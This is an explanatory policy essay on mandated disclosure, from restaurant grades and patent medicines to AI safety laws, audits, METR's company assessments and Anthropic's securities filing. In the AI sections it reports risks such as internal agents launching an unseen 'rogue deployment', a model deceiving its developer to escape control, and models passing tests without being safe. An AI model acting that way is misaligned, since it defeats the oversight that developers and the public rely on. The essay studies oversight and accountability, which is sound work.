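Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, a reply to a paper of the same title. They confirmed that admissions fell in Los Angeles compared with California as a whole, but accepted that the difference was not significant compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the cards might also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties. That is possible, since restaurant chains operate across county lines, but the outbreak is a simpler explanation and fits the timing better.

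Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the other two findings, so the cards may well have changed where people ate. A later experiment suggests that where customers see the information matters. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that when the review site Yelp showed San Francisco's hygiene scores, intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to the others. A special alert on the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9% and made those restaurants less likely to receive a second alert.

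Restaurant grades can also become less informative. The Transparency Policy Project cites research by Ho that found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring by inspectors in New York. It also notes some evidence that inspectors become more lenient over time. A B now costs the owner money, so inspectors face more pressure to give an A. If nearly every restaurant has an A, diners learn almost nothing from the card.

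### The case against mandated disclosure

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider concluded in 2011 that mandated disclosure had been a "spectacular failure", and expanded the argument into a book in 2014. A disclosure helps only if lawmakers choose the right facts, the company presents them properly, and the customer reads them, understands them and uses them to make a better decision. If each of these five steps succeeded 70% of the time, independently of the others, disclosure would help about 17% of the time (0.7⁵).

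Ben-Shahar and Schneider add that disclosures compete with one another. Each one seems nearly free to the lawmaker who proposes it, so lawmakers keep adding more, and customers end up reading none of them. They think shorter forms help only partly, because a mortgage is complicated however short the form is. They once accepted the Los Angeles grades as an example of simplification that worked, but later expressed doubts about the fall in illness.

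Other research on disclosure gives them some support. Ho and colleagues cite a study that found report cards on American nursing homes barely affected where patients went. Another study found that report cards on heart surgery did more harm than good. Hospitals can improve their published death rates by treating healthier patients, so the sickest people may find it harder to get an operation.

Their objection is strongest when a disclosure depends on ordinary customers reading it. Almost no patient looks up a trial's registered plan, but Goldacre's team did, and patients benefit if such checks make researchers more careful. Shareholders also seem to have gained from the 1964 securities law, although few can have read every report. In *Fudging the nudge*, Ho likewise recommends publishing detailed inspection data so that specialists can check how well a food-safety programme works and explain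 it to the public.

### Why some rules worked better than others

Medical journals got a quicker response than Congress did. Trial registrations jumped within months under the journals' rule, which carried no fines, while sponsors of most of the trials covered by the 2007 law reported results late or not at all, despite the threat of large fines. Part of the difference is that registering a trial takes much less work than reporting its results and is less likely to embarrass anyone. But an editor can also reject a paper with very little effort, whereas a regulator has to bring a case against a company that will fight it. The officials who enforced the 1906 Act had the same difficulty. A gatekeeper's threat is credible when it is easy to carry out, provided that the gatekeeper doesn't depend on the company for money. Adams wanted newspapers to refuse patent-medicine advertisements, but they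 depended on the advertisers for money.

Disclosure also works better when sellers have to commit to what they will report before they know what will make them look good. A researcher who registers an outcome in advance can't later switch to a more favorable one without leaving evidence. The Swiss issuers, by contrast, disclosed an important fact but could still redesign the product around it.

A disclosure rule needs somebody who can check whether the disclosure is true. Government chemists could test a syrup for morphine, and Shkel could compare a bank's stated costs with its prices. The 1912 ban on fraudulent cures was hard to enforce because nobody could test whether a maker believed his syrup cured coughs.

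Disclosure is easier to force when some companies expect to gain from it. Some producers supported the 1906 Act to get ahead of competitors, and E-Loan gave away credit scores for its own commercial reasons. These companies had much less to lose than those whose secrets were at stake.

The companies that had to disclose still kept the secrets that mattered most to their business. Makers of patent medicines had to name their opiates but not their recipes, and Fair Isaac had to reveal its scores but not its formula. These limits made the rules easier to pass and easier for companies to accept. But a customer could learn that a syrup contained morphine, or that her credit score was 640, and still not know whether the syrup worked or how to raise the score.

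## Which pressures for disclosure now bear on AI developers

Much like makers of patent medicines after 1906, AI developers must disclose certain dangers but can keep secret how their products are made. By the end of 2026, three American states and the European Union had passed such rules for advanced models. The largest developers had also made promises to the White House and let a few outsiders examine their internal systems. Anthropic had filed to sell shares, which meant disclosing its finances.

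### Three state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first state law specifically on frontier model safety and transparency, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It covers companies that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, and its main duties apply to those with over $500 million in yearly revenue. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must summarise their risk tests and state how far outside evaluators took part. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days.

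The public sees only part of what companies disclose. Under the California Legislature's *SB 53*, companies send the emergency office confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and neither these nor the incident reports are open to public-records requests. An earlier version of the bill would have made companies publish the internal risk assessments. A later analysis by the legislature lists the removal of that requirement among a series of amendments, which also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted false statements made reasonably and in good faith.

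SB 53 doesn't require anyone outside a company to check what the company publishes. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, for example when a company fails to publish its framework or report an incident. Whistleblowers can sue over retaliation, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*. The amendments removed contractors from this protection. Employees are therefore the most likely people to expose a false report.

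New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies to developers above the same revenue threshold and also requires them to publish a safety framework. They must report a critical incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million.

Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says it is the only one of the three state laws that requires third-party audits, which large developers must undergo every year from 2028. An auditor could check whether a developer took the precautions it describes, while the California and New York laws rely on the developer's own description.

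All three laws mainly make it harder for developers to hide accidents and avoid blame. They do little to help rivals, since companies can describe their precautions without revealing how they train their models, and California lets them redact trade secrets.

The definitions of a reportable incident leave gaps, however. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the California and New York laws with a federal draft from June 2026, and notes that the state laws generally count an event as a critical incident only if it causes actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to escape control, which counts even if no harm results. A developer whose model broke into another company's computers during a test, without damaging anything, might not have to report it.

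SB 53's threshold for computing power may also be too high. According to Kaplan, most Claude models released in 2026 fall below it, so the law would not require a report before their release, although Anthropic publishes reports on its models anyway.

### European rules and the size of the fines

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must then assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents to the authorities. Developers of smaller general-purpose models must still publish a summary of their training data, adopt a copyright policy, and tell businesses that build on their models what the models can and cannot do.

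The European Commission enforces these duties. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, while keeping trade secrets confidential. Developers that refuse a regulator's questions now risk a fine. The training-data summary is also meant to help copyright holders, but OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra is too general for an author to learn from it whether the company used her book.

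The European fines are also much larger, at up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, New York's maximum fine for a first violation equals less than eight minutes of revenue, while 3% of a year's revenue would be about $2 billion, or 11 days' revenue.

The state laws probably depend more on the risk of leaks and customer backlash than on fines. If a fine were the only risk, a large developer would save money by hiding any incident that threatened to cost it more than $1 million in lost business. But any employee who knew about the incident could reveal it, and customers might forgive an accident more readily than a cover-up.

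### Promises to the White House

The federal government has relied on voluntary agreements, some of them secret. In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order on models that could help with hacking. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government early access. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises companies to plan for up to 30 days of government access before a release.

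The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports, citing a source, that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework, and that officials had not clearly defined which models it covered. Smaller developers worry that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

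If they are right, disclosure to officials could make secrecy towards everyone else more profitable. A customer might pay more for a model because the government had examined it, without knowing what the examiners looked for or whether they were satisfied. The label "guaranteed" under the 1906 Act gave Lambert's Syrup of Pine Tar a similar advantage.

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed a further agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's preferred term for AI). Later reports list xAI under its parent company, SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an external auditor also checks it, and an independent committee of the board receives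 all the reports. The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

In December the companies agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December and to aim for a first meeting of the board committee by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

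An auditor who informs the directors but not the public could still make ignorance less useful to the company. Once a board committee has read a report about a fault, the directors can't easily claim that they didn't know, and a court might later order the company to hand the report over. But the same prospect may tempt a company to choose an auditor who writes mild reports.

Two weeks before the accord, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other campaign groups wrote to the Senate to warn about voluntary measures (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They called existing commitments a step forward, but said they "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to", and asked for mandatory, independent audits.

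### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have since proposed such a requirement in different forms. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, none of which is yet law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with a system for evaluating advanced models and the power to block dangerous ones.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both would leave testing to independent organisations. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would instead place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use and before release. It would therefore do the most to end secrecy about unreleased models, but most of its measures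 would not start for 18 months.

Outside testers are useful only if they don't depend too much on the companies they test. The version of the FRONTIER Act that Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July tried to address this by requiring a yearly report on evaluators' independence, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). It also proposed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. A full year of maximum fines for one violation would equal about two days of Anthropic's revenue at its recent rate.

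CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI endorsed mandatory outside reviews in September. A company that already pays for assessments has less to lose from such a law than a competitor that doesn't, and scrutiny puts it at less of a disadvantage if its rivals must accept it too.

A federal law could also reduce disclosure. The June draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden Assembly Bill 2013, the California training-data law that xAI is fighting in court. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan argued in its *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) that California's law burdens small and open-source developers as well as the largest ones. The draft's replacement for that law would have concentrated reporting on frontier developers. None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws.

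### How METR examined four companies

The non-profit METR had no legal right of access when it examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) records that it nevertheless had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to unpublished information, such as how the companies used those models themselves. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs on its own without people knowing.

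The companies had agreed to this access, and the law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) helped METR structure the assessment and negotiate the agreements. Because access was voluntary, a company that disliked the results could decline to take part next time. It could also stop giving METR the access and tokens (free use of its models) that support METR's wider research. There is no sign that this dependence softened the report, whose main finding was unflattering, but an evaluator that relies on repeated invitations has less power than a medical journal that can reject a paper.

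In *Total research transparency would be nice*, METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026) describes the questionnaire that METR used to get information from the four companies. Every question had to be obviously connected to the risk that models would act against their developers' wishes. METR could ask, for example, whether a model's design let it reason in strings of numbers instead of English, but not for a detailed description of the training process. All four companies said they used no such design. The evaluators could investigate only dangers they had already thought of, although an open question might have revealed others.

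Staff at each company passed the answers to senior colleagues, lawyers and communications teams before METR got an official reply. The companies could then decide what to remove before publication. For months, only a small group at METR could see and discuss all the material. When the group could consult more people, those people raised considerations it had missed.

The companies controlled who came in, what those people could see and which facts they could publish, while METR controlled the conclusions. Readers could therefore learn that METR was worried without seeing all of its reasons.

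METR has since tried to settle in advance what companies should provide. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it asks developers to analyse whether their training might be hiding evidence of worse behaviour, whether their internal agents could do serious harm without getting caught, and how much AI is speeding up their research. A second round of assessments ran from August to October 2026.

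### Why an audit may not be enough

An auditor normally compares what a company did with an accepted standard. Kitchen inspectors, for example, know how cold a refrigerator should be. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that no such standards exist for the risk that people will lose control of AI. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control, and a good score on a behavioural test may mean only that training taught the model to pass it. Most of the companies' safety claims are too vague to prove or disprove, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions.

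If a company's commitments are vague, an audit could be accurate and still tell the public very little. Suppose a company promises to monitor its agents "appropriately". An auditor can confirm that the monitoring exists, but she has to use her own judgement to decide whether it is appropriate. Cotra therefore wants evaluators to investigate open questions and publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible, so that other scientists can draw their own conclusions.

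Cotra expects that disclosure would let developers copy each other's safety methods, which they find hard to share privately for legal and social reasons. Independent scientists could help write the standards, and she thinks they would put more weight on safety because they have less to gain from fast progress. Readers could also tell careful evaluators from lenient ones.

The last of these benefits applies to the new audits in Illinois and the White House accord. An audit whose evidence stays secret is a credence good, because the public can't judge its quality even after reading the conclusion. A strict auditor and a careless one might both report that a company's controls were adequate. If companies can choose their auditor, the careless one is likely to win more business. Published evidence would let specialists expose weak audits, as they exposed weak medical trials by comparing them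 with their registered plans.

Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to remove some commercially valuable information. Her organisation published the methods of its investigation into the attack on Hugging Face, but not the prompts or code it used. Readers would still have to trust that the evaluators were not lying.

Useful evidence about safety can also help a competitor, which is why Anthropic cut material from METR's October assessment. A detailed account of how a company monitors its agents could also show an attacker where the monitoring is weak. These objections to disclosure are stronger for some kinds of evidence than others. For instance, the number of times monitoring missed a dangerous action reveals much less than a list of the actions it cannot detect.

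### If everyone could see the research

In July Cotra had discussed a much more radical proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that was part of a plan for an agreement between the United States and China. Under "total research transparency", everyone could see anything that any AI researcher could see, such as training code or a model's design, and could run any experiment that a company's researchers could run.

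With total transparency, outsiders would no longer have to guess in advance which facts mattered, as METR did with its questionnaire. Rules could also be simpler, because people would see when a company broke the spirit of a rule while complying with its wording. Cotra thinks researchers at rival companies would be especially good at spotting violations, since they have the expertise and want competitors to follow the rules. They may be less eager than she hopes, if Google DeepMind's reported reluctance to publish OpenAI's weaknesses is typical. But people with no product to protect could also look for violations.

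The plan keeps the weights secret, even from the companies' own researchers, along with customer data and a little other sensitive information. This deals with one security objection, because a thief could not simply copy a finished model. The main objection is still that anyone with enough computing power could follow the published methods to train a similar one.

Cotra concedes that the plan would wipe out enormously valuable intellectual property and require the United States to give up much of its lead over China. Developers would lose nearly all the protection from rivals that makes secrecy valuable. Leading companies would lose more than others because they would reveal more than they learned. Companies might also do less research into better methods, although Cotra might see slower progress as an advantage. She expects the world to settle for a more limited system based on outside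 auditing, and regards METR's work as a prototype for it.

### Buyers and insurers

Large buyers can ask for information without waiting for a law. In December 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies that buy language models to request documents such as the developer's acceptable use rules and model card. The policy came from an executive order against political bias in AI, so it was not designed to uncover catastrophic risks. Under the order, officials should also avoid demanding weights or other sensitive technical data where practicable. A seller that breaks the terms can lose the contract and have to pay for removing the model. These requirements make developers disclose more to a customer but let them keep most of their secrets from rivals.

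OpenAI has proposed making government assessment a condition of federal purchases. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that such a rule would be only as strong as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that would have to keep up with every new frontier model. OpenAI's plan relies on a private assessment industry that barely exists. The institute suggests that the government might do the work faster and more independently itself, since there are only about five frontier developers to examine.

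Insurers have mostly reacted to opacity by withdrawing. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several, including AIG and WR Berkley, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. An underwriter at another insurer told the newspaper that the models were too much of a black box. Opacity costs money here, because someone else has to bear the risk that the insurer refuses. A developer might respond by showing an insurer its safety evidence in confidence, which could get it a policy without any public disclosure.

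### What investors learned about Anthropic

Anthropic's securities filing of 2 November 2026 revealed facts that no AI safety law had required it to publish. According to Fortune, revenue grew 47% from the second quarter to the third, after growing about 144% the quarter before. The company went from an operating profit to an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power. It had also committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure.

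Anthropic's filing showed that its growth had slowed and its costs had jumped, which a company trying to impress customers would be unlikely to volunteer. Competitors and suppliers could read the figures too. Although the filing didn't include how much computing each model had used, it gave rivals a good idea of the scale on which Anthropic planned to compete.

Anthropic accepted this exposure because it wanted to sell shares to the public. American law also gives it a strong reason to be accurate. If the documents for a share offering misstate or omit something important, buyers who lose money can generally recover their losses from the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. If a developer sold $50 billion of shares and the price fell by 10% when a concealed fault came to light, its investors could claim up to $5 billion, 5,000 times New York's maximum fine for a first violation.

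The threat applies only to facts that matter to the share price. A company has to warn investors about a fault in its model if the fault could lead to expensive lawsuits or lost sales. It has much less reason to tell them about a danger that would harm other people but not the company.
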